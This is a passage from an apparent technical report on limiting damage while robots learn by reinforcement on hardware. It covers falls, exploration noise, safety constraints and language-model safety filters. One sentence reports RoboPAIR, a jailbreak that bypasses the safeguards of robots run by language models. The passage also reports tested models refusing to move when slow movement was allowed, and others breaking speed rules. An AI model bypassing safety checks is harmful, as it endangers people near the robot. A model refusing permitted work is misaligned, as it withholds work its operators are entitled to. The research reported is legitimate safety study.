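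The conclusion also covers only falls. Raising the gains makes a motor push harder for the same distance from its target, about 2.4 times as hard on the T1. Haarnoja and colleagues kept the Minitaur's gains low for this reason. The T1 learned five times as fast with high gains, so they would increase total gear wear only if the gears wore more than five times as fast per minute. Bohlinger and Peters did not measure gear wear. Metal fatigue rises steeply with load, so an increase of that size is possible, but stiffer joints also stay closer to their targets and may not need to push as hard. Mirroring avoids the problem because it changes only how the computer uses the recordings.

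Even the faster method produced about 440 falls in 13 minutes of experience, or roughly one every two seconds. If a person needed two minutes to lift and check a real humanoid after each fall, collecting that experience would take almost 15 hours.

### Many robots at once

A team can also finish sooner by running several robots and pooling their experience. Haarnoja and colleagues designed their software so that adding a robot would only require adding another data-collection program. Ten robots that each run for one hour finish nine hours earlier than one robot that runs for ten. But their combined operating time is still ten hours, so at 6 falls an hour they still fall 60 times. For this comparison, $T$ has to be the combined operating time of all the robots.

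Short training times in simulation make it easy to overlook how much experience a robot needs. Smith and colleagues mention a project that trained a larger quadruped, ANYmal, in 20 minutes, during which simulated copies of the robot gathered 80 hours of experience. Collecting that much experience on hardware in the same time would take 240 robots, which together would do 80 hours' worth of damage.

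Spreading the work across several robots changes when repairs are needed. If learning uses up the whole life of one gear, a single robot will need a new gear, whereas ten robots may each finish with nine tenths of a gear's life left. The ten robots don't need repairs yet, but together they have used the same amount of gear life.

Parallel learning may need more experience in total. A robot that keeps acting while the computer is still processing earlier data repeats mistakes that an updated policy might have avoided. According to Smith and colleagues, the follow-up Minitaur project used the same basic algorithm as the original but needed about half as many samples, because it updated the policy after every step instead of collecting data and learning in separate processes. Both projects used single robots. A large fleet would produce data faster, so its computers would have more data to process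 in the same time.

Sharing data between different models of robot is harder. When Bohlinger and Peters trained one policy for the simulated G1 and T1 together, the G1 took 60 minutes to learn to walk instead of 13, and fell an average of 1,760 times instead of 443. The T1 did not learn to walk within the 83 minutes. They suggest that a network designed to account for each robot's body might do better.

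### More updates per step

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of learning updates the computer performs per step of physical experience. Raising it takes more computing time but no extra movement.

In the STRIDE simulations, increasing the updates per step from two to four worked well for a learner without mirroring or high gains. The G1's average time to walk dropped from 49 minutes to 30, and its average number of falls from 1,942 to 855. The T1's average time dropped from 82 minutes to 53, and its average number of falls from 3,250 to 2,108. With two updates per step, several runs had failed to learn at all within the time limit.

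On a physical robot, the computer has to finish its learning updates before the next command is due, or do them later. Bohlinger and colleagues tried a standard algorithm with 20 updates per step on the HoneyBadger robot and had to halve the number of commands per second to fit them in. After 40 minutes and 43 falls, the robot moved at barely more than a centimetre per second. With CrossQ, a newer algorithm that needs only one update per step, the robot reached 0.85 metres per second after 15 falls. The algorithm and the smoothing filter also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates, but it shows that sample-efficient learning doesn't have to rely on more updates.

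A high ratio can also make a policy worse. The critic learns partly from its own estimates. Its target for an action is

$$y = r + \gamma \bar V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\bar V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state that followed. If the critic overrates that state, the next update copies part of the error into its estimate for the action that led there. Many updates on a small amount of data can spread such errors and fit the critic to accidents in the recordings. The policy then moves towards the overrated actions.

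As and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, use an existing mathematical result to explain when this becomes dangerous. Let $J(\pi_0)$ be the expected reward of the policy at the start and $J(\pi_N)$ its expected reward after $N$ rounds of improvement. Then

$$J(\pi_N)-J(\pi_0) \ge \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(A^{\pi_n}(s_t,a_t)-2\,|\epsilon(s_t,a_t)|\Big)\right]$$

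The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than what the current policy would normally do, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the critic's estimate. If an action is better by 1 point and the error is 0.3, the term in brackets is 0.4 and counts towards a guaranteed improvement. If the error is 0.8, the term is −0.6 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. The policy may still improve, but it may also lose behaviour it had already learned.

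The same error term causes the downward spiral in robots that start with a policy from simulation. In a simulated test with slightly altered physics, As and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the rewards a race car actually obtained. With ordinary updates, the critic's estimates were too high in a large share of the situations the car got into. With their more cautious settings, most of the errors stayed close to zero.

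### How to stop a robot unlearning

On the physical robots, the most important remedy was to make only one small policy update for every 20 critic updates. This gives the critic time to correct its errors before the policy acts on them. In simulation, the team also tried 1, 5 and 10 critic updates per policy update, and learning became more stable as the number increased.

Another remedy was a warm start, in which the robot runs its imported policy unchanged for a while so that the critic begins with real-world data. The Panda arm did this for 20 episodes, and the Go1 quadruped and the race car for 5 each. Without the warm start, the Go1 and the car performed much worse, but the arm still learned well. Even with a warm start, training stayed highly unstable without the cautious policy updates.

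The team also ran each experiment four times in a row and carried the recordings over from one trial to the next. The learner at first drew half its examples from the old recordings and half from new experience, then gradually moved to new experience alone. All three robots learned faster as the store of recordings grew. Data from the simulator also steadied the learning, even without a warm start. Using more new data at the beginning improved final performance but made training less stable.

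Some failures came from simple software mistakes. The learning algorithm keeps an older copy of the critic, called the target network, to calculate its targets. If engineers load the trained critic but forget to load the copy, the targets no longer match the critic and the robot starts to lose what it has learned.

As and colleagues tested update-to-data ratios from 4 to 128 in simulation, where higher ratios reduced the experience needed until the benefit levelled off. On the physical robots, they chose 5 for the arm and the car and about 1 for the Go1 to keep learning stable. Smith and colleagues had used 20 on the A1 without instability, but their robot started from scratch, so its critic had no simulator physics to unlearn. Smith and colleagues found that the two changes that helped most were the high ratio and normalising the signals inside the critic network.

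Under the damage formula, unlearning adds to damage in two ways, because a robot that gets worse takes longer to reach the required performance and probably makes more mistakes in the meantime. The remedies should therefore reduce damage. The results from As and colleagues support this only indirectly, though, because they report rewards rather than falls or breakages.

### Moving faster

A robot can also finish its practice sooner by moving faster, for example by making twice as many grasps an hour. If each grasp did the same damage as before, the practice would take half as long, the damage per hour would double and the total damage would stay the same.

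When a robot learns faster by moving faster, each mistake usually does more damage. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm moving twice as fast hits with four times the energy. If damage grew in proportion to that energy, damage per hour would rise eightfold, because mistakes would also come twice as often. Learning would take half as long, so the robot would do four times the damage in total. How damage actually grows with energy depends on what the arm hits and which part takes the load.

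The evidence from walking experiments is mixed. Koryakovskiy and colleagues presumed that the simulated Leo's faster steps did more damage on landing, but did not measure the damage. Of the four runs in which the HoneyBadger learned to walk forward, the one with the fewest falls produced the fastest gait. A faster robot therefore need not fall more often, but the number of falls doesn't show how hard the robot landed.

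Sending commands more often also saves time. The HoneyBadger received 40 a second, compared with the A1's 20, so it collected 20,000 steps in half the time. But if the learner adds new random noise to every command, the joints also receive twice as many random jolts per second. Bohlinger and colleagues needed a filter to keep these from harming either the learning or the robot.

### Lowering the damage rate instead

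Engineers can also reduce $\bar d$ without changing the learning time. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025), the slides for a doctoral defence at the German Aerospace Center, lists wear and tear from exploration as the first challenge, ahead of sample efficiency. Raffin's main solution is the smooth exploration that protected the tendons of the humanoid neck.

The usual method calculates each command as

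$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma)$$

where $\mu(s_t)$ is the policy's preferred action and $\epsilon_t$ is a new random number at every step. Raffin's method, called generalised state-dependent exploration, replaces the random number with a random function:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon(z_t;\theta_\epsilon), \qquad \theta_\epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_\epsilon)$$

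Here $z_t$ are features that the policy network computes from the state, and $\theta_\epsilon$ are the function's random parameters, which the learner redraws only occasionally.

In a simplified case with one feature, the noise is $\theta_\epsilon z_t$, with $\theta_\epsilon = 0.2$. If a joint moves slightly and $z_t$ changes from 0.50 to 0.52, the noise changes from 0.100 to 0.104. With independent noise of a similar size ($\sigma = 0.1$), two successive values would typically differ by about 0.14, some 35 times as much. The smooth noise still pushes the joint away from its usual path, so the learner gets data on what happens there without the motor jerking back and forth.

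But Raffin also reports in the thesis that smoothness trades off against performance, so the gentlest setting may leave the robot with a worse policy or a longer training time. By the break-even rule, if smoother exploration cuts the damage rate to a quarter, learning can take almost four times as long and still do less damage. The comparison no longer makes sense if smoothing stops the robot from ever reaching the required performance.

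Filters involve the same kind of compromise. In HoneyBadger simulations, Bohlinger and colleagues got the highest rewards with no filter, while an ordinary smoothing filter resulted in few falls. They chose a filter that smooths slow movements but barely changes fast ones, which gave nearly the same high rewards and nearly as few falls.

Other measures lowered the rate of failures with little apparent downside. Smith and colleagues changed the A1's default stance, around which the policy chose its joint angles, because the real robot had failed less often with a different posture in early trials. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues halved the HoneyBadger's falls by adding reward penalties for turning, tilting and using high torque, and the robot still reached the same speed.

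Raffin also gives the robot a rough solution to start from. For DLR's quadruped bert, each joint follows a simple wave, and reinforcement learning only adds corrections. Learning from scratch gave a speed of 0.14 metres per second. Hand-tuned waves gave 0.16 on their own and 0.19 with learned corrections, and optimised waves with corrections gave 0.34. Raffin lists these waves among his ways of limiting wear, but the speeds don't show how much wear the waves prevented. A built-in rhythm may not help every robot. It made almost no difference to learning time in the STRIDE simulations with stiff joints, and it set off the HoneyBadger's safety stops.

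A more direct method is to let the learner explore but take control away before it falls. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, use a separate controller that steers the robot back towards a stable posture whenever it strays too far from one. They argue that the number of falls on the way to good performance, rather than the final reward, limits training on real robots. In three simulated walking and running tasks, their method caused between 21 and 255 times fewer falls than PPO, a standard algorithm, and earned at least as much reward. It still needed the large amounts of experience typical of training in simulation, so the improvement came from a lower fall rate, and they do not present the method as ready for hardware. Someone also has to build this controller beforehand and decide how far each robot may stray before it takes over.

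## Constraints: what must be specified, and who specifies it

A *constraint* is a limit on states or actions that the learner must respect, however much reward it would gain by breaking it. It is stricter than a damage penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. A constraint must be in place before the robot reaches the danger, so it requires some advance knowledge of the danger.

### Why safety needs prior information

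Suppose that a robot has two actions it has never tried, A and B. One of them breaks its arm, and nothing the robot knows or senses tells them apart. The learner picks A with some probability $p$ and B otherwise. If A is the harmful action, the arm breaks with probability $p$. If B is, it breaks with probability $1-p$. Whatever $p$ is,

$$\max(p,\,1-p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so in one of the two cases the learner has at least an even chance of breaking the arm. A larger network or a faster computer can't lower that figure, because there is no data to work with. The robot could refuse both actions, but only if it knows that doing nothing is safe, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

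Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings behave. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise hold that a learner with no knowledge of the dynamics can't guarantee safety at every step.

The argument rules out certainty that an untried action is safe, but the action may still be very likely to be safe. If one untried action in 1,000 is harmful, a random choice is safe 99.9 per cent of the time. The risk of harm grows with repetition, though. The A1 made 1,000 random movements in its first minute, and at that rate of harm a robot making as many would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one harmful movement.

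The argument also applies only when the robot has no information that distinguishes the two actions. A model of the arm might predict that B bends the elbow backwards, or a demonstration might show that A is harmless. Warning signs can help too, if the robot knows how to read them. For example, a gripper might be learning how hard to squeeze a part that cracks above 40 newtons. An engineer knows that the force rises by at most 10 newtons for each step on the gripper's dial. The gripper measures 20 newtons at setting 1, so it can safely go up to setting 3. It tries setting 2, measures only 25 newtons, and can now go up to 3.5. The robot has extended its own limit without cracking the part, but it first needed the 40-newton limit and the maximum rise of 10 newtons per step. If the force actually rose by 30 newtons per step, going from setting 1 to setting 3 would have produced 80 newtons and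 cracked the part.

So a robot can find some limits for itself, and nobody has to write them all down beforehand. It just can't start from nothing.

### Fixed limits

The simplest constraint is a number that the command may not exceed. For torque, the software takes the value $\tau$ that the joint controller asks for and clips it:

$$\tau_{\text{sent}} = \min\big(\max(\tau,\,-\tau_{\max}),\;\tau_{\max}\big)$$

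Software can enforce a torque limit by clipping commands. If the limit is 20 newton-metres and the controller commands 35, the motor receives 20. The software can clip target angles in the same way, so that a knee never receives a command to bend beyond its range. For a workspace limit, it calculates where a command would put the robot and rejects the command if that position is outside a permitted box. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) specifies such a box for a Unitree G1 humanoid, extending 5 metres each way from the centre of the floor and 2 metres up.

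The robot's maker usually knows the torque and joint limits, which depend on the motors and gears, but the experimenter has to set the workspace limits to suit the room. These limits are easy to check and work with any learning algorithm, although they don't replace physical guards or an emergency stop.

Fixed limits on individual quantities, such as joint angle or speed, can still permit dangerous combinations. Two legs can collide while every joint is within its range. A limb can also be at a permitted angle but moving too fast to stop before it reaches a forbidden one. Some dangers have little to do with force or position. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms controlled by large AI models, notes that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water.

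### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learner that acts, moves from state to state and collects rewards. The constrained version adds a second score, called the cost, for whatever the experimenter wants to limit. The learner then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the most cost the experimenter will accept.

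Suppose the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, and an episode ends when the robot falls. With $d = 0.1$, the robot may fall in one episode out of ten on average. That would permit about 40 falls over the 400 episodes the Minitaur needed. The constraint limits an average, so it doesn't forbid any particular fall. It also doesn't cover any kind of damage that the experimenter left out of the cost.

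Many algorithms solve the problem by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost and maximising

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The software raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below. This resembles the damage penalty in OopsieVerse, except that the software finds the weight instead of the researchers, who choose the acceptable amount of damage. The drawback for a physical robot is that $\lambda$ rises only after the cost has occurred. Vignola and colleagues point out that such algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged and may exceed the limit before then.

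Their own method requires $J_c \le d$ in every episode, including the first. It keeps a set of possible models of the robot that fit the data so far, and tests each new policy in simulation on all of them. If three models predict costs of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12, and the limit is 0.1, the learner may not use that policy. As the robot gathers data, the models' predictions converge and the learner can use bolder policies.

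This method requires people to supply a rough model of the robot at the start, for example from a simulator or old recordings, with a bound $B$ on how wrong it can be. They must also provide assurance that at least one policy stays below the cost limit, with some margin, in every model within that bound. Given these and some technical assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that the method stays within the limit with high probability. They also report safe learning on physical hardware.

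A vague starting model makes the guarantee more expensive to compute. To have probability $1-\delta$ that at least one of $M$ sampled models lies close to the truth, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\left(1-\exp\!\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2+\phi\right)\right)\right)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $d_x = 1$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a bound of $B = 1$ calls for 12 samples and a bound of $B = 3$ calls for 732. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer samples are enough in practice. However, if the real robot differs from the model by more than $B$, the proof no longer applies, however many samples the computer draws.

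### The control barrier function

A control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may approach a danger. The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive at a safe distance, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The robot may then take only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary, it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

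Take a cart that is moving towards a wall. Let $h$ be its distance from the wall, $x$. The distance shrinks at the cart's speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha x$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the cart may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the wall, but at up to 0.2 when it is 0.1 metres away. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres per second at that point, the software sends 0.2 instead. If the cart always drives at the limit, its distance from the wall shrinks as $x(t) = x_0 e^{-\alpha t}$ but never reaches zero.

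This works only if the cart can slow down as fast as the rule demands. Following the limit exactly takes a deceleration of $\alpha^2 x$, which is 0.4 metres per second squared at 0.1 metres and 4 at 1 metre. Suppose that the engineer relied on a figure of 4, but on a dusty floor the brakes manage only 1.5. At 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second, the cart still stops within about 1.3 centimetres. At 1 metre and 2 metres per second, it needs

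$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1.5} \approx 1.33 \text{ metres}$$

where $b$ is the braking deceleration. The cart has only 1 metre and hits the wall at 1 metre per second.

The failure begins far from the wall, where the rule permits high speeds, so an engineer who tested the cart only at close range would miss it. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1.2 would solve the problem at this distance, because the cart would enter the last metre at 1.2 metres per second and need to brake at only 1.44 metres per second squared. A sensor error can also defeat the rule. If the distance sensor reads 5 centimetres too high and $\alpha$ is 2, the software still permits 0.1 metres per second when the cart touches the wall.

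Finding a suitable $h$ is much harder for a legged robot, because how close it is to falling depends on the positions and speeds of many joints at once and is less obvious than the distance to a wall.

### The shield

A shield also replaces dangerous actions, but it usually works from a model with a finite number of states. The software author lists the states, the actions and the states that each action might lead to, and marks the forbidden states. A program then marks every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. During learning, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and lets the policy choose among the others.

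Imagine a wheeled robot on a tiled floor that ends at a staircase. At each step it can change its speed by at most one tile per step, and then it moves. If it is one tile from the edge and travelling at two tiles per step, it will go over even if it slows to one. The program therefore marks that state, although the robot is still on the floor. If the robot is three tiles away at the same speed, the shield makes it slow down, because holding its speed would put it in the marked state.

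The shield guarantees safety for any sequence of actions, but only if the robot moves as the model predicts. On a wet floor, braking may fail. A robot two tiles from the edge and moving at two tiles per step would then go down the stairs, even though the dry-floor model treats that state as safe. To make the shield step in earlier, the person writing the model would have to anticipate wet floors and add "the robot may keep its speed" as a possible result of braking.

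### The recovery controller

Barrier functions and shields are *safety filters*, which correct one action at a time. A *recovery controller* instead takes over until the robot is back near a normal posture, such as standing upright. The experimenter chooses this posture and a measure $\mathcal D(s)$ of how far state $s$ is from it. The policy acts in the *safe region*, where $\mathcal D(s) \le \rho$, and the recovery controller acts outside it.

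The radius $\rho$ has to leave the recovery controller enough time to act. Suppose a robot can't save itself once it tilts by 30 degrees, and it typically topples at 60 degrees per second. If the controller takes over at 15 degrees, it has a quarter of a second to recover. If it needs 0.4 seconds, it has to take over at 6 degrees, which a learning robot may reach on almost every step.

The controller can be either a planner that uses a model of the robot or a policy that engineers trained earlier. Both kinds can fail, so the safe region guarantees only that the controller will attempt a recovery. When Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7 per cent of the recovery attempts ended in a fall.

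### Who supplies what

The table shows the usual division of work. In a small laboratory, one person may do all of it.

| Constraint | What people supply | Usual supplier | What it guarantees | If the input is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | maximum torques, joint ranges, workspace | robot maker for the hardware, experimenter for the workspace | every command stays within the numbers | a "permitted" command breaks something |
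| Constrained Markov decision process | cost function and limit $d$; for safety during learning, also a model with bounded error and a safe starting policy | experimenter, with the software author's algorithm | average cost of at most $d$, often only after learning | uncounted damage goes unlimited, or early episodes break the limit |
| Control barrier function | safe distance $h$, constant $\alpha$, braking and delay figures | experimenter for $h$, robot maker for braking, software author for the filter | the robot stays inside the boundary | the robot crosses the boundary, perhaps at speed |
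| Shield | list of states, possible results of each action, forbidden states | software author for the model, experimenter for the forbidden states | no permitted action leads to a forbidden state in the model | the robot enters a state with no safe way out |
| Recovery controller | distance measure, safe region, controller | experimenter for the region, software author for the controller | a takeover at the edge of the region, but not a successful recovery | the controller takes over too late or fails |

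The stronger guarantees in the table require more detailed inputs. A torque limit needs one number per joint, whereas a barrier function needs a model of how the whole robot moves. The inputs also often come from different people. An experimenter who trusts a manufacturer's braking figure may not know that the manufacturer measured it on a clean floor.

### Critics that learn from earlier failures

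A machine could supply some of these inputs instead. One candidate is a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of failure in the way an ordinary critic estimates reward. Its target for an action is

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 if the action caused a failure and 0 if it didn't, and $Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$ is the estimated risk of the next state and action. If an action leads safely to a state from which the robot fails half the time, its risk is a little under 0.5. The software can then block every action with a risk above, say, 0.1.

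Daneshmand and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Thananjeyan and colleagues in which a recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate crosses a threshold. In an older system by Eysenbach and colleagues, the robot learns a reset policy alongside its task. The robot abandons the task when the reset policy's value estimate suggests that it couldn't get back from the next state.

With this kind of critic, people don't have to describe the dangerous states. But the critic needs failures to learn from. If the data contain none, every target is based on $c = 0$ and the data provide no evidence that anything is dangerous. A few safe trials are also weak evidence that an action is safe. It takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that an action fails less than once in 1,000.

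The examples of failure can come from a simulator or from another robot that has already failed, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and how much risk to accept. A critic trained only on falls won't flag an action that strips a gear.

### Constraints from demonstrations

A demonstration contains information about safety even if the demonstrator never states a rule. If a person moves an arm around a vase, the recording includes at least one path that doesn't break it. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, a system that uses a single recording to replace the person who would otherwise watch the robot and correct it.

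As the robot practises, the software slides a window along the recorded path and measures how far the gripper is from the nearest point in the window. If the distance exceeds 2 centimetres, the software steers the gripper back to within 5 millimetres of that point. It doesn't intervene if the nearest point lies behind the robot, because steering it backwards would undo progress. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the software moves it to a safe point on the recording and replays the next part of the demonstration. In the experiments with a fixed starting position, the guidance switches off permanently once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

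Liu and colleagues tested this on two physical arms and six tasks, such as inserting plugs and hanging up a spoon. After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL inserted a USB plug in all 50 test attempts. An earlier method that used 20 demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in 20 of 50. On five of the six tasks, AutoSERL also reached full success at least as fast as a method that relies on corrections from a person. So the software took over a job that people had been doing during training. The results measure success rather than damage, so they don't show whether AutoSERL protected the arm as well as a person would.

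People also did some of the safety work before training began, by recording the path at a safe distance from obstacles, choosing the recovery points and setting the thresholds. If somebody later put a box across the path, the software would guide the arm into it.

Learning a general rule from demonstrations is harder, because a recording doesn't contain the reasons for a movement. If an operator never moves faster than 0.3 metres per second, that may be the safe limit, or the operator may just be careful. If the operator carries every cup around a laptop, they may be trying not to spill on it, or that route may have been easier. The learner has to guess which of these habits matter for safety, unless it forbids everything it hasn't seen, in which case it will learn little.

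### Rules that language models write

Since about 2024, robotics researchers have also tried rules in ordinary language. In AutoRT, Ahn and colleagues gave a language model a "robot constitution", a list of rules about safety and the robot's abilities, and had the model check its own plans against it. People wrote that list by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a hand-written list can't cover every unusual situation a robot will meet.

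In one approach, AI models write the rules. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, one model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and another edits the picture to include it. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. A further step summarises the rules into a constitution, and an "auto-amending" process revises them to handle difficult cases.

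To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judges in 84.3 per cent of cases. Generated constitutions did better than hand-written ones or none at all, and auto-amending raised one of them from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. These figures measure agreement about instructions, not how safely a robot behaves. Models wrote the generated constitutions, but people still supplied the judgements used to test them.

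Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 separates general knowledge of danger from knowledge of a particular robot. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) based its scenarios on reports from American hospitals. They based its robot rules on a list they drew up with industrial safety standards in mind. Five people judged each injury scenario.

The leading models of September 2025 did well on the general questions. Three of them averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy in identifying the most likely injury in a written scenario. They were less accurate about the effects of an action, and two of the three did much worse with videos than with text. All the models did badly on the robot rules. Under one rule, the robot could lift 10 kilograms with each arm, had to use both arms for 10 to 20, and couldn't lift more. The model had to point to the objects in a picture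 that the robot could handle. Models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, most often because of the shape or type of the gripper. The researchers had designed the pictures to contain such traps, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Further training on only 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models a lower violation rate than any of the others.

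The third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and tests models that direct a robot's other software. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists the four abilities it tests: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, keeping it from attempting tasks it can't do, and asking a person when something is unclear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model stops a humanoid when a person comes close and resumes work once the area is clear. They also report that its average error in timing an event in a video is 0.96 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels almost half a metre in that time. Google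 DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Language models as safety filters

A language model can also check a robot's actions against rules that people have written. Bajrami and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, gave four small models five simple rules based on an international standard for industrial robots. For example, the robot must move at no more than 30 per cent of full speed if a person is within 1 metre, and must stop if the person is within half a metre. The models handled 40 sessions of 100 commands each. The tests used text and invented sensor readings, with no robot.

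Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never. GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session, and its average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 when the researchers shortened its record of the conversation to save computing. Some models refused to move when slow movement was allowed, and only Gemini consistently slowed down. A few lines of ordinary code would have enforced all five rules every time. Bajrami and colleagues therefore suggest leaving such limits to code and using language models for rules that are hard to put into numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

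*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model reasons about the meaning of an action and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Another advantage of ordinary code is that persuasive wording cannot change its limits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions RoboPAIR, an attack that uses carefully worded instructions to bypass the safeguards of robots that run on language models, often with a 100% success rate.

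Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on tasks where the danger lies in the meaning of an action, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. Their system, LEASH, gives the controlling model a written safety policy and has a second model check its decisions. The second model reviews the overall task, then each proposed action, and finally any moment when the gripper is about to open or pour. It uses the camera images to give a safety score from 0 to 1. The robot may proceed only if the score is above a set threshold.

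The table shows how often the robot caused harm or came dangerously close to it, for example by moving a knife over someone's hand. Each figure for simulation comes from 276 runs.

| Controlling model | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 runs | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
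| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH reduced harm in every comparison. The results on the physical arm are encouraging but rest on few runs. Even if the true harm rate were 20 per cent, 13 independent runs would all be free of harm about one time in 18. Part of the remaining harm with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement, which a check on the meaning of an action can't correct.

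Much of the improvement may come from the written policy rather than the second model. In simulation, the check on the overall task stopped only about half of the unsafe requests, and the controlling model, which had access to the policy, refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the second model separately. They wrote the policy themselves and expect users to adapt it to their own surroundings.

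None of the controlling models was learning during these tests. LEASH could in principle check a learning policy too, since it doesn't need access to the internals of the model it supervises, but it would have to check whole movements rather than individual commands. The A1 sends a new command every twentieth of a second, and one general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues tried as a checker took about 20 seconds per decision. So they switched to faster models, which added little time to a run, but a run took about four minutes and often needed only about ten checks.

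### What people still have to decide

Machine-made constraints save people some work. AutoSERL doesn't need an operator to correct the arm throughout training, and an experimenter who uses a language model doesn't have to list every object that water would ruin. In the two-action problem, the model can distinguish many harmful actions from harmless ones before the robot tries either.

That knowledge still comes from people, but from different people, who supplied it earlier by writing the training texts and judging the examples. It also comes from past accidents. The hospital records behind ASIMOV-2.0 grow by about 500,000 injuries a year. Many robots can easily reuse this information, along with its mistakes. While a wrong torque limit endangers one type of robot, an error in a language model about what a child can safely hold would affect every robot that relies on the model.

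The ASIMOV-2.0 results suggest a limit to the knowledge models can supply. Models were far more accurate about which injuries are likely than about what a given gripper can hold. No training text contains facts such as the wear on a gripper or the grip of a particular floor, so the robot's maker or experimenter still has to measure them.

Other inputs are choices rather than facts. Someone has to decide how many falls are acceptable, how high a safety score has to be, and whether a robot may carry a knife near people at all. In the LEASH tests on the physical arm, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely and successfully moved a cleaver around a person's hand or passed someone a knife, and in many of these trials the robot didn't try. Whether not trying is a fault or sensible caution depends on what the robot is for. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend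 one constitution for all robots, because the rules have to suit local laws and customs. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, makes the related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic that a good score doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Whoever decides this has a duty to get it right, and needs to know both the site and the robot.

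## What constraints cost in learning speed

A constraint lowers the damage rate but may lengthen the learning time. By the break-even rule, it reduces total damage only if the rate falls by a larger factor than the time grows. A constraint can slow learning by ruling out the best behaviour, by making the robot use experience to prove that new states are safe, or by filling the data with actions the policy did not choose. It can also speed up learning by giving the robot less to search, reducing the time lost to resets and showing it examples of good actions.

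### Limits that rule out good behaviour

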